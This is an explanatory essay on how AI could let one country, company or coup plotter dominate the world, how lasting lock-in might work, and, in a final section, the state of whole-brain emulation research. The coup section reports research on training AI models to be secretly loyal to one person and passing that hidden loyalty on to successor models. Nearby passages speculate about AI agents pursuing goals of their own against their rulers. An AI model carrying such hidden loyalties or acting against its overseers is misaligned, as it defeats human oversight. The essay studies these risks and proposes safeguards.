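A country might come to dominate without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) imagines a time when AI and robots can do all work, so larger economies grow faster. If countries neither trade nor copy one another, the largest one pulls away. In the essay's equation, a country that starts with output Y₀ produces the following after t years:

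Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

The constant k is the same for everyone. Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output and an annual growth rate of 10%, and all the others trade freely as a single bloc.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 10, so it must stop holding before then, but the leader is already far ahead by year 9. A country that started below 50% would also fall behind if everyone else traded. The United States now produces about a quarter of world output. Forethought notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

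No country can make advanced chips alone, so a leader that stopped trading would lose output at first. Forethought suggests that everyone's output might fall to a third of its previous level. Their shares of world output would then stay roughly the same, and an economy that doubled every few months would soon recover.

Forethought is more worried about copying. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside America. American AI companies could earn a great deal by directing German workers in German factories to build robots, but those robots would be in Germany, where they could build more robots. For America to outgrow the world, its government would have to forbid many of American companies' most profitable sales. Forethought thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort, most likely by an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on chips.

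A country might make a temporary technological lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest could stay ahead even after others matched its technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of the solar system.

A single company would find this harder. Forethought imagines a company that has a monopoly on the best AI and acquires $1 trillion of machinery, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. To overtake the rest of the world within nine months, the company would have to double its stock every month (2⁹ = 512). Forethought's estimate for the period just after human-level AI is closer to one doubling a year. Forethought thinks the company probably wouldn't succeed, though a later note calls the scenario more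 plausible if a software explosion comes first.

### Leaks, copies and suppliers

Companies give rivals useful information when they sell or even announce their products. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computation to answer. Forethought thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train their own models on answers from a model they pay to use, a method called distillation.

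American agencies and AI companies tried to stop distillation by Chinese developers in 2026. For the next two months, according to the Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), Chinese companies released no model that attracted much attention, and critics said the copying must have been essential. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. It cut the gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the best closed ones from 12 points to three on one widely used index. She Zongming considers this a clear counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. It is some evidence against that claim, but Moonshot might have collected useful answers from American models before the defences improved.

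A thief who stole a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the model but would still need chips to run it. The copy would also soon be out of date. If the leader's models doubled in capability every month, one stolen three months ago would be an eighth as capable as the current one. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

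Nobody knows whether copying would speed up along with everything else. In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one reader argues that it would not, because human engineers would still take so long to dismantle a new product and work out how to make it that it would be obsolete by the time they finished. Tom Davidson, who wrote the essay, replies that the copiers would have AI too, and that copying is easier than inventing. Much of the disagreement is about how far behind the copiers' AI would be. Davidson accepts that after a very fast software explosion, a six-month gap might equal a millionfold difference in effective computing power, and that copying could then be too slow. But if software improvement stalled while new factories took years to build, the followers would have time to get equally good AI.

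Suppliers also have some power over the leader. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes many of those chips. Davidson thinks a company like ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the second-place AI developer. The reader replies that a superintelligent AI could get around ASML by hacking it, buying it, or paying its suppliers to switch sides. This would be easier to do to one company than to a whole supply chain that governments were trying to protect.

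### Deterrence and sabotage

A country with nuclear weapons can threaten a rival that has much better AI. According to Pimpale, the threat works only if the country's leaders are able and willing to order retaliation, enough weapons survive the first attack, and the retaliation does damage that the attacker cares about. An attacker could try to kill the leaders, destroy every missile and submarine, or build defences that stop whatever is launched in return.

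Superintelligent AI might help with all of these. But missile defences need factories as well as designs, and the attacker could not rehearse the whole attack. If it missed one submarine, the attacker could lose several cities. It would therefore need great confidence in weapons that nobody had used in a war.

Rivals might also attack the leading project before it gained a decisive advantage. According to Pimpale's summary of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept that such an advantage is possible in theory, but argue that other countries would have strong reasons to prevent it by hacking or bombing the project. Pimpale adds that AI development is currently quite vulnerable to both.

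The threat restrains a leader only if rivals can see how far ahead it is and have time to respond. It could also start a war over a mistaken estimate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents a thought experiment in which the past century happened ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Governments judging a rival's AI project at that speed would probably make more mistakes.

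### How large the gaps are now

The gap between open-weight and closed models is the easiest to measure. Raschka (2026) counted the days that open-weight models took to match earlier scores by closed ones in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. In May, Epoch AI had found that the gap had averaged four months since the start of the year.

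The gap seems to be larger in cybersecurity. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated it at four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten in earlier tests. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026. Public tests may also understate how far the followers lag. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to train for.

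None of these figures measures how far the leading company is ahead of its closest rival. She describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as taking turns in the lead during the autumn of 2026, which suggests a smaller gap among them.

A three-month lead is not decisive at the present pace of progress. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the estimate Chan and colleagues used, a follower three months behind has about 63% of the leader's efficiency. If progress were ten times as fast, the same three-month gap would leave the follower with about 1%.

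The real lead could already be longer or shorter than the gap between released models, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. OpenAI's staff, for example, probably had GPT-6 Astra about two months before the public did. Suppose a company's released model is three months ahead of a rival's, and its best internal model is two months ahead of its released one. If the rival has no better model in reserve, the real lead is five months. If the rival's internal model is four months ahead of its released one, the real lead is one month. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing, so a lead might grow considerably before it appeared in any public comparison.

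### When a lead would be decisive

A leader would have a good chance of dominating the world if most of these conditions held together:

- The fastest part of the takeoff is shorter than the leader's head start.
- Most of the speed-up comes from the leader's own secret research.
- The leader can quickly turn better AI into weapons, robots or control of other people's computers.
- It has enough chips and factories, or can get them without its rivals' consent.
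- Rivals cannot retaliate effectively, or do not realise in time that they need to act.
- The leader is willing to use its advantage.

Dominance is much less likely if the takeoff lasts many years and ideas spread freely, or if building factories and running experiments takes the leader so long that others develop comparable AI. Essential suppliers could also keep several competitors in business. Nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike should deter conquest, but they would not stop a country from peacefully outgrowing the others unless somebody was prepared to threaten war to prevent it.

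Governments can influence some of these conditions in advance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. But wide access is also dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

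## Coups, treaties and lasting control: other ways to a singleton

A singleton could form without anyone winning a technology race. Bostrom's definition covers any agency that can block all threats to its rule and control the main features of its domain, however it came to power. The United Nations can do neither, because it depends on contributions from its members and five of them can veto action against themselves.

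An agency with both powers might still be hard to notice. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that guarantees security, enforces a few background rules and otherwise leaves people alone. Even without a government, a moral code whose followers favour one another might become a singleton. If followers trade only among themselves, outsiders lose little by ignoring the code while followers make up 10% of the world economy. Once followers make up 90%, outsiders give up most trade, so even people who dislike the code have a reason to adopt it. The code would count as a singleton only if followers could detect cheats and it was detailed enough to coordinate the whole world's actions.

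Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, which he thought more likely than not. His main evidence is the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. The trend has been uneven, since the European empires broke up in the twentieth century and the United Nations grew from 51 members to 193. Bostrom expected better surveillance and lie detection to make a singleton easier to create, but thought cryptography might make central control harder. The hypothesis is easier to accept because it has no deadline and covers everything from a world tyranny to a shared morality, but this also makes it little help in predicting whether anyone will rule the world this century.

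### Taking power with fewer people

Nobody can rule alone. In August 1991, a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow and gave up within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of soldiers and officials. A head of state might replace them with AI systems that obey the head of state personally, whatever the law requires. Someone at an AI company might train models to be secretly loyal to them, and those models could pass on the loyalty if they helped train their successors. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons.

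According to one theory in political science, a leader stays in power by satisfying a "winning coalition", the people whose support the leader needs, and the size of that coalition affects how the leader spends money. Goldstein and Salib (2026) use this theory to defend democracy in *Liberalism Forever*. With $10 billion to spend, a leader who depends on 1,000 generals and officials can give each of them $10 million. A leader who needs 50 million voters can give each only $200, and will usually win more support by spending the money on roads, schools or research, which benefit everyone at once. An automated army and civil service would shrink the coalition, perhaps to the few people who control the AI.

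Those people would also have less to fear from a revolt. In a well-known economic model that Goldstein and Salib describe, elites gave poor people the vote because the poor could not trust them to keep a promise to share their wealth once the danger of revolution had passed. If revolution were hopeless, elites would lose that reason to share power. Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology might also give citizens powerful weapons, and that AI agents may have goals of their own and so come into conflict with the leaders they serve. Such conflict would be a problem for a dictator, but AI that ignored its ruler might ignore the public as well.

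A successful coup would give the plotters control of one country. To create a singleton, they would still have to dominate the others, which is most plausible if the captured country already had a decisive lead in technology. Coups in the leading AI powers therefore matter most here. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, that outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and that armed forces use AI from several suppliers. These measures would be much easier to introduce while armies still consist mostly of people. Chan and colleagues point out that a group with secret access to advanced AI might not need an automated army at first, because it could use the AI to persuade key decision-makers.

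### Singletons by agreement

States might instead bind themselves by treaty. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over atomic energy and offered to give up its bombs once inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Either order would have left one side exposed if the other cheated, and the plan failed.

AI might make cheating on treaties easier to detect. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines two countries that train all their military and police AI to obey a treaty between them, and let each other check. A general can lie about intending to uphold a treaty, but if inspectors understood an AI's weights well enough, they could find out whether it would comply. Both countries might want such a treaty because it would spare them wars and economic conflict.

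Nobody can yet reliably read a large model's goals from its weights. Even if inspectors could, they would have to be sure they had seen every model. A country could show them a thousand obedient robot battalions while running a disobedient AI in a hidden data centre. Arms control has long faced this problem of counting what the other side has. Better AI would only partly solve it, though a very large data centre's electricity demand is hard to hide.

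A treaty would create a singleton only if it included every power able to threaten it and could deal with new threats as they arose. A treaty between two countries would not be enough unless they were strong enough to control everyone else, and neither would a worldwide ban on a single weapon. Bostrom thought support for a broader agreement might grow gradually as arms races and similar problems became more obvious, or suddenly after a catastrophe. The League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. He also saw an advantage in forming a singleton before anyone had a decisive lead, because the members could agree to share the benefits more equally than a winner would.

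### Would control last?

The worst dictatorships of the twentieth century were fairly short. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China allowed people to resume relatively normal lives after Mao. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), asks whether this was inherent in totalitarian rule or just luck.

Caplan argues that such a regime depends on finding successors who still believe in it. While freer countries exist, it has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant. He concludes that the main political danger is movement towards world government, and the main technological danger is anything that helps solve the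 problem of succession.

To last indefinitely, a regime would need an extremely low risk of falling in any given year. If the risk were 1% a year, its chance of surviving for a thousand years would be about 1 in 23,000. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would have to reduce the annual risk to about 0.07%. An even chance of lasting a million years would require an annual risk of less than one in a million.

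Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could make institutions this stable. MacAskill summarises the method, starting from a power that already dominates the world and wants to preserve some constitution:

1. Train an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Put the AI in charge of the army and police, or make their robots obey it, and have them prevent anyone from building rival forces.
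3. Store copies of the AI in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original regularly to check that the working versions, which go on learning, still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means. A constitution can lock in a feature of society without forbidding all change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count a feature as locked in once the range of its possible long-run outcomes has become much smaller, even if it keeps changing within that range.

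Other technologies could remove the usual causes of change. Rulers who did not age would need no successors. They might also design the next generation, human or artificial, to approve of the regime. MacAskill notes that such a dictatorship could do without surveillance, because nobody would want to rebel.

Robin Hanson doubts that minds which never die would have stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he observes that cities, firms and nations can outlive any person and often change their values greatly. Software can also last forever in principle, but programmers usually replace it eventually. Regularly comparing an AI with a stored original partly answers this doubt, since no city or firm has ever had such an original. But the original would have to apply its constitution to situations its makers never imagined. If they had written "one person,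 one vote" and somebody then made a billion copies of a digital citizen, a perfectly faithful AI could give an answer they would have hated. The method also preserves any mistake the developers made when they first trained the AI.

Goldstein and Salib object that the argument starts from a strong assumption, that some institution has "uncontested military and economic dominance". The enforcers might also disagree, especially if they were many AI agents with different goals. If somebody achieved such dominance and could train AI reliably, long-lasting control would be quite plausible, but both conditions are doubtful. *AGI and Lock-in* explains much more about how to keep a world order than about how to obtain one.

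Expansion into space would make control harder. An order sent to a colony 100 light-years away could not produce a visible response for 200 years, by which time the colony might have built its own defences. The founders could put a copy of the enforcing AI on every ship, but this would work only if the copies stayed faithful without supervision. Even a perfectly stable government would probably meet competition from aliens in about a billion years, according to Hanson, so its rule would not be eternal, but a bad government could do great harm in that time.

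Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this century might shape the very distant future, admitted in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that his discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". It relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. *AGI and Lock-in* makes the technical part of the argument much stronger.

### The hazards of many powers

A divided world would still have wars and arms races, possibly with much more destructive weapons, and could also race for resources in space. Bostrom cites a model of Hanson's in which colonists who burn resources to travel faster arrive first and claim the next star system, so those who conserve anything lose out. A singleton could prevent this by limiting how fast colonists travel.

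Competition can also produce a world that nobody wanted, even without violence. Suppose half the world's economy spends a little on art, leisure and care for the weak, and grows by 4% a year, while the other half spends nothing on them and grows by 5%. After 500 years, the first half has less than 1% of the total. Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* discusses the agricultural revolution as a historical case. Many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than foragers, but farming fed more people per acre, so farmers could spread and displace those who preferred the old life. Assadi considers world government, strong global coordination, and technology that favours defence as remedies. Such technology would let a society survive without competing.

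Goldstein and Salib are less worried. They compare these fears to Marx's prediction that industrial capitalism would end in crisis, but wages rose and democracies built welfare states. They also doubt that whoever first claims the resources of space will keep control of them, since Standard Oil had an enormous early advantage and no longer dominates the oil market. But Standard Oil operated under a government that could break it up. Rival states have no such authority above them, though a singleton would provide one.

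A multipolar world could also become locked in. MacAskill thinks individual countries could use AI to make their own constitutions permanent, and that they might coexist like that indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack. If those countries were all dictatorships, the outcome would be hardly better than a single permanent dictatorship.

### The hazards of one government

Bostrom accepts that a bad singleton would be worse than a bad state because all of civilisation would depend on it. A badly run country may fall behind its neighbours, copy their inventions, lose people to emigration or be invaded. Its citizens may also see that life is different elsewhere, as East Germans could by looking at West Germany. The citizens of a bad singleton would have nowhere else to go and no other society to compare it with. Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, similarly argues that people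 harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet".

In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. He thinks this danger outweighs many of those that world government is supposed to prevent. In an extract on Econlib (2008), he warns that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for creating such a government. He calls his estimate guesswork, and it predates modern AI, which might help a totalitarian government solve the succession problem he identified. His warning applies mainly to world governments with broad powers. An agency that could stop wars and inspect data centres, but not run schools or newspapers, would be less dangerous, provided it could not extend its own powers.

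In Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson worries that a world government might decay as empires do, with no outsider to replace it. He points out that large software systems, legal codes and empires tend to become more tangled and harder to change as they age, while industries and ecosystems keep improving because new firms and species replace old ones. He presents decay as a risk to investigate, and asks whether keeping the government simple and modular would be enough to prevent it.

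A bad world government might at least end through decay. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that a world government run by present methods would probably not last long, and that he worries more about a competent one with bad goals. He has in mind futarchy, his proposal that voters choose goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. A world futarchy with the goals of preserving itself and keeping its residents content might suppress every rival while the population dwindled towards extinction. Capable AI could also give a government this dangerous competence.

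Democracy might protect a singleton from some of this. Goldstein and Salib argue that voters can notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge without knowing which policy is best. They think this ability becomes more valuable as the future becomes harder to predict and bad rulers become harder to outlive. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could also keep a variety of societies within it, which would give voters something to compare.

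Goldstein and Salib envision a federation of many levels, with rules that become weaker as they cover more territory. A top level that could only ask members to keep the peace would not be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, but one that could control the most important matters and stop any member from overthrowing the system would be, even if most planets governed themselves.

MacAskill has proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself safe and then debate, for centuries if necessary, before doing anything irreversible. He accepts that this would mean locking in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in later. Hanson replies that any authority strong enough to prevent irreversible changes for that long could also impose its own values permanently.

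## What it would take to emulate a human brain

Nobody has yet emulated a whole brain, not even that of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 170 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. To emulate it, engineers would have to scan a brain finely enough to see the synapses, work out the rules by which its neurons respond and change, and run the resulting model on a computer.

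Sandberg and Bostrom set out a roadmap for whole-brain emulation in 2008, when the field was almost entirely theoretical. They didn't know how much biological detail an emulation would need, so their estimates of the computing power required for a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report that microscopes, recording methods and computers have all improved greatly since then, but that it is still unclear how much detail is necessary. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

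They also keep the roadmap's distinction between a simulation and an emulation. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the original, while an emulation also has to reproduce the internal processes behind them at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on your diary might imitate your style very well, but it would probably make something up if you asked about a childhood memory you had never written down. An emulation of your brain would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

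### Scanning

Technicians first preserve the brain with chemicals and remove it from the skull. They cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, photograph each one with an electron microscope, and line up the images to form a three-dimensional volume. Software traces every neuron from one image to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. The process destroys the brain, and no method of scanning a whole living brain comes close to this resolution.

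The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so researchers usually want to image the brain in voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres wide. At 20 nanometres, a human brain contains about 1.5 × 10²⁰ voxels. At 10 nanometres, the raw images would take up 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes.

Expansion microscopy does not require an electron microscope. Technicians soak the tissue in a polymer that swells, like the absorbent material in nappies, until the tissue is perhaps 20 times as wide. An ordinary light microscope can then resolve the synapses. Coloured labels can also show which proteins are present, whereas electron microscopes produce grey images with little chemical information.

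| Method | Volume one machine scans | Machine-years for a human brain | Shows synapses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope with 91 beams | 6 mm³ a year | 190,000 | Yes |
| Expansion with a standard light microscope | 1.3 mm³ a year | 900,000 | Yes |
| Expansion with much faster optics | 75 mm³ a year | 16,000 | Not yet demonstrated |
| X-rays from a particle accelerator | 1 mm³ a minute | About 2 | No |

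An electron microscope of this kind costs up to $10 million, and about as much again to maintain for three to five years. Scanning a human brain in five years would take about 38,000 of them. At $1 million to $20 million each, including maintenance, they would cost roughly $40 billion to $800 billion.

The option in the third row of the table is much cheaper. Sixteen thousand light microscopes at $175,000 to $250,000 each would cost about $3 billion to $4 billion and finish in a year. But this estimate assumes that engineers can combine the fastest existing optics with the tissue preparation method that gives the sharpest images. It also leaves out staff, chemicals and data storage, and every extra round of protein labelling would require more imaging.

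In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions each, because the project would already own the microscopes. The estimate multiplies the estimated cost of a mouse connectome by about 1,000, at current equipment and storage prices, and assumes that software will do almost all the proofreading.

Mapping a whole human brain would be impractical with current methods. The largest piece of human brain scanned finely enough to trace its neurons is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Expert reviewers spent over 3.5 hours correcting the tracing of each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. Google's tracing software PATHFINDER reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. If it did as well on a whole human brain, the remaining work would still occupy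 about two million people for a year. The research organisation E11 Bio is trying to make tracing easier by giving each neuron its own combination of coloured proteins, so that software can recognise the same cell on both sides of a damaged section.

The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome, in 1986, to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Lowering that to about $1 billion would require another 10,000-fold drop, to one cent per neuron.

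### What a wiring map leaves out

The largest brain map to date is of a male fruit fly, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types in the brain and the nerve cord that links it to the body. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even though AI did much of the tracing. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons.

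Just under 5% of the neurons in the male fly's brain are missing from the female's or differ from hers, yet males and females respond quite differently to the same things. An emulation that got 95% of a brain's neurons right could therefore still behave quite differently from the original.

Even a perfect map of a brain's connections, called a connectome, would not be enough to build a working brain. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that a connectome shows how many synapses connect one neuron to another, but not exactly how strong they are, how long a signal takes to cross them, or how readily each neuron fires. Modellers have to measure these things separately, take them from other studies, or guess.

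Zanichelli and colleagues consider this lack of data a more fundamental limit than computing power. The history of worm models supports this view. Schons points out that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, over six times as many as the worm has, but there is still no good emulation of a worm.

Ideally, researchers would record every neuron in a living brain and adjust the model until it behaved the same way. They have recorded about half the neurons in a worm and about 80% in a zebrafish larva, but the fish recordings sampled activity only about once a second, far too slowly to catch individual signals. In mice they can record about a million neurons out of 70 million. In people, a probe inserted during brain surgery has recorded around 100 at once. Recording every neuron in a mammal will be very hard because light scatters in brain tissue.

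The alternative is to infer how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry. Some evidence suggests this can work, since the size of a synapse in a mouse's cortex reliably predicts its strength. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to learn such relationships in worms, fish and flies, where they can measure both structure and activity, and then apply them to larger brains. One team has already recorded the activity of over 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva and then scanned the same animal's brain.

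Flies may be too easy a test, however. Mineault notes that the wiring of fly brains is very similar across individuals and determines much of what those brains do, whereas the mammalian cortex depends more on learning.

### Flies in virtual bodies

The best-known fly model, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, is simple. Its more than 127,000 neurons, taken from a female fly's connectome, all have the same electrical properties, and the team adjusted only one number, the strength of a synapse. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis to feed. Of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, 91% were correct.

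This is good evidence that wiring determines a lot of a fly's simpler behaviour. But the model's neurons fire only in response to a stimulus, unlike real ones. The model also leaves out most effects of neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits respond when, for example, an animal is hungry.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, connected this model to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's announcement. In the video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

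1. Contact with virtual food or dust activates the corresponding sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads through the connectome.
3. A few of the neurons that carry commands to the body set the speed and direction of walking, or trigger grooming or feeding.
4. Separate controllers move the legs, which changes what the fly senses next.

Eon acknowledges several limitations. Its staff set by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body, and they used only a handful of a fly's more than 1,000 command neurons. The walking controllers learned by imitating real flies, so the brain model steers the legs but doesn't compute their movements. Visual signals reach the brain model but have little effect on behaviour. Learning and hormonal changes are largely missing.

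Two weeks later, the neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues showed how little such a video can prove. They connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a fly's body, trained an artificial network to translate between them, and got the fly to walk. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes another researcher, Srinivas Turaga, who says that a random network might work as well in Eon's setup, and that Eon has not published enough detail for outsiders to tell. Shiu accepts that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

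A fair test would be to scramble the connectome, keep everything else the same, and see whether the behaviour disappears. Eon's model would probably do better on this test for feeding and grooming, where its predictions come from the wiring, than for walking.

The male connectome set off another wave of demonstrations in September, with fly brains apparently playing Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault examined how they worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The Beat Saber model had trained heavily on one song, could not play others, and made little use of its visual input. Some projects put a flexible trained program on top of the connectome, and others altered the connectome by training, so the original wiring hardly mattered. Mineault considers it an unsolved research problem to build a complete loop from the senses, through an intact connectome, to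 the muscles.

The new maps should help, because the male connectome includes the nerve cord that Eon's model lacks. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes another map, which traces the nervous system's links with the rest of the body and suggests that much of the body's control comes from local circuits.

### Learning

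None of these flies learns the way a living fly does. A living male can remember that a female rejected him or that he lost a fight.

Brains change on several timescales. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and biologists understand this response fairly well. A burst of activity can strengthen or weaken a synapse for a second or so, while learning can change it for hours or much longer. Neurons also grow new synapses and lose old ones over days and weeks. The slower the change, the less anyone knows about its rules.

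The methods that show synapses and their chemistry in the most detail work only on dead tissue, so researchers can't use them to follow the same synapses for several days as an animal learns. To find the rules by which synapses change during learning, researchers could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in different ways, and preserve them at different times. At $100 a measurement, a million measurements would cost $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $10 billion. It is unclear how many they would need, or whether neurons in a dish follow the same rules as neurons in a brain.

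An emulation without these rules might respond sensibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form lasting memories. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, an online summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), does not list learning among the requirements for a "minimal brain emulation". Schons's own essay includes it, along with hormones and some cells other than neurons. Schons's standard is more useful here, because an emulated worker would need to remember instructions.

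Slightly wrong rules could also cause problems. Sedatives such as benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, as does lack of sleep, although neither rewires the whole brain. An emulation might at first be recognisably like the original person but become steadily less so as small errors accumulated, and a test lasting a few minutes would not reveal this.

### Running

The 2025 report includes an estimate for a moderately detailed human model. It divides each neuron into five parts, updates everything 10,000 times a second, and includes the brief changes in synapses but not long-term learning. In operations per second, it needs:

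- **Neurons:** 86 billion × 3.45 million = 3 × 10¹⁷
- **Synapses:** 170 trillion × 80,000 = 1.36 × 10¹⁹
- **Total:** about 1.4 × 10¹⁹

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second of the kind such a model needs. (Its advertised speed for AI is much higher, but relies on circuits for multiplying large, dense tables of numbers, which don't suit a brain's sparse connections.) The arithmetic alone would therefore take about 209,000 chips. Reading the state of every synapse from memory 10,000 times a second would be even harder and could require millions of chips.

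A brain emulation could skip most synapse updates. Neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second on average, so a program could leave each synapse alone until a signal reached it. Memory would then be the main limit. With some allowance for learning, the state of all the synapses would fill about 3.5 petabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so storing that much would take roughly 40,000 chips. If engineers could delete the weakest synapses without harm, one petabyte and about 10,000 chips might be enough. Nobody has tested this on a working emulation.

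In a forecast prepared for *AI 2027*, the world's stock of AI chips reaches the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. The table is based on an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per H100.

| H100s per emulation | Emulations on all the world's AI chips | Emulations on 1% of them | Cost per hour of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 40 | $20,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 20 | $40,000 |
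| 40,000 | 1,000 | 10 | $80,000 |

These emulations would think at about human speed. To keep up with a real brain, the chips have to complete each update and exchange signals within 100 microseconds. With 20,000 chips, calculating the state of the neurons takes about 11 of those microseconds, which might allow an emulation to run five times as fast as a person, but not ten.

Existing simulations run much slower than a real brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 chips. At its slowest, it took about two minutes to simulate one second. They extrapolated the wiring from MRI scans, which are far too coarse to show individual cells, so the project was more a test of the computers than of a theory of the brain. Schons attributes the slowness mainly to chips waiting for signals from one another. Faster processors alone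 won't fix this, because processing speed has grown much faster than the speed of communication between chips over the past two decades.

### How much detail is enough?

All these estimates for running an emulation assume that five parts per neuron are enough. A more realistic model might need hundreds of parts, or need to include the glial cells that surround neurons and the hormones and other molecules that drift between them. The range in the 2008 roadmap shows how much this matters. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, 15 H100s could do the arithmetic, though they couldn't hold all the synapses in memory. At 10³⁰, all 40 million together would be several hundred million times too slow.

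The uncertainty also affects scanning, because the scan would destroy the brain. If modellers later discovered that they needed to know the location of some protein, they could not go back and look. Current methods can label about 20 proteins in the same tissue, but Schons warns that accurate models might need hundreds.

Experiments on small animals could help settle how much detail an emulation needs. Researchers could build a detailed model of a fish or a fly, remove one feature at a time, and see which removals made its predictions worse. They would also need to stimulate or silence neurons in the living animal, because models with quite different settings can produce the same ordinary activity. The model can't be expected to match the animal exactly, since a real brain doesn't respond identically to the same event twice. The roadmap proposed accepting any error smaller than this natural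 variation.

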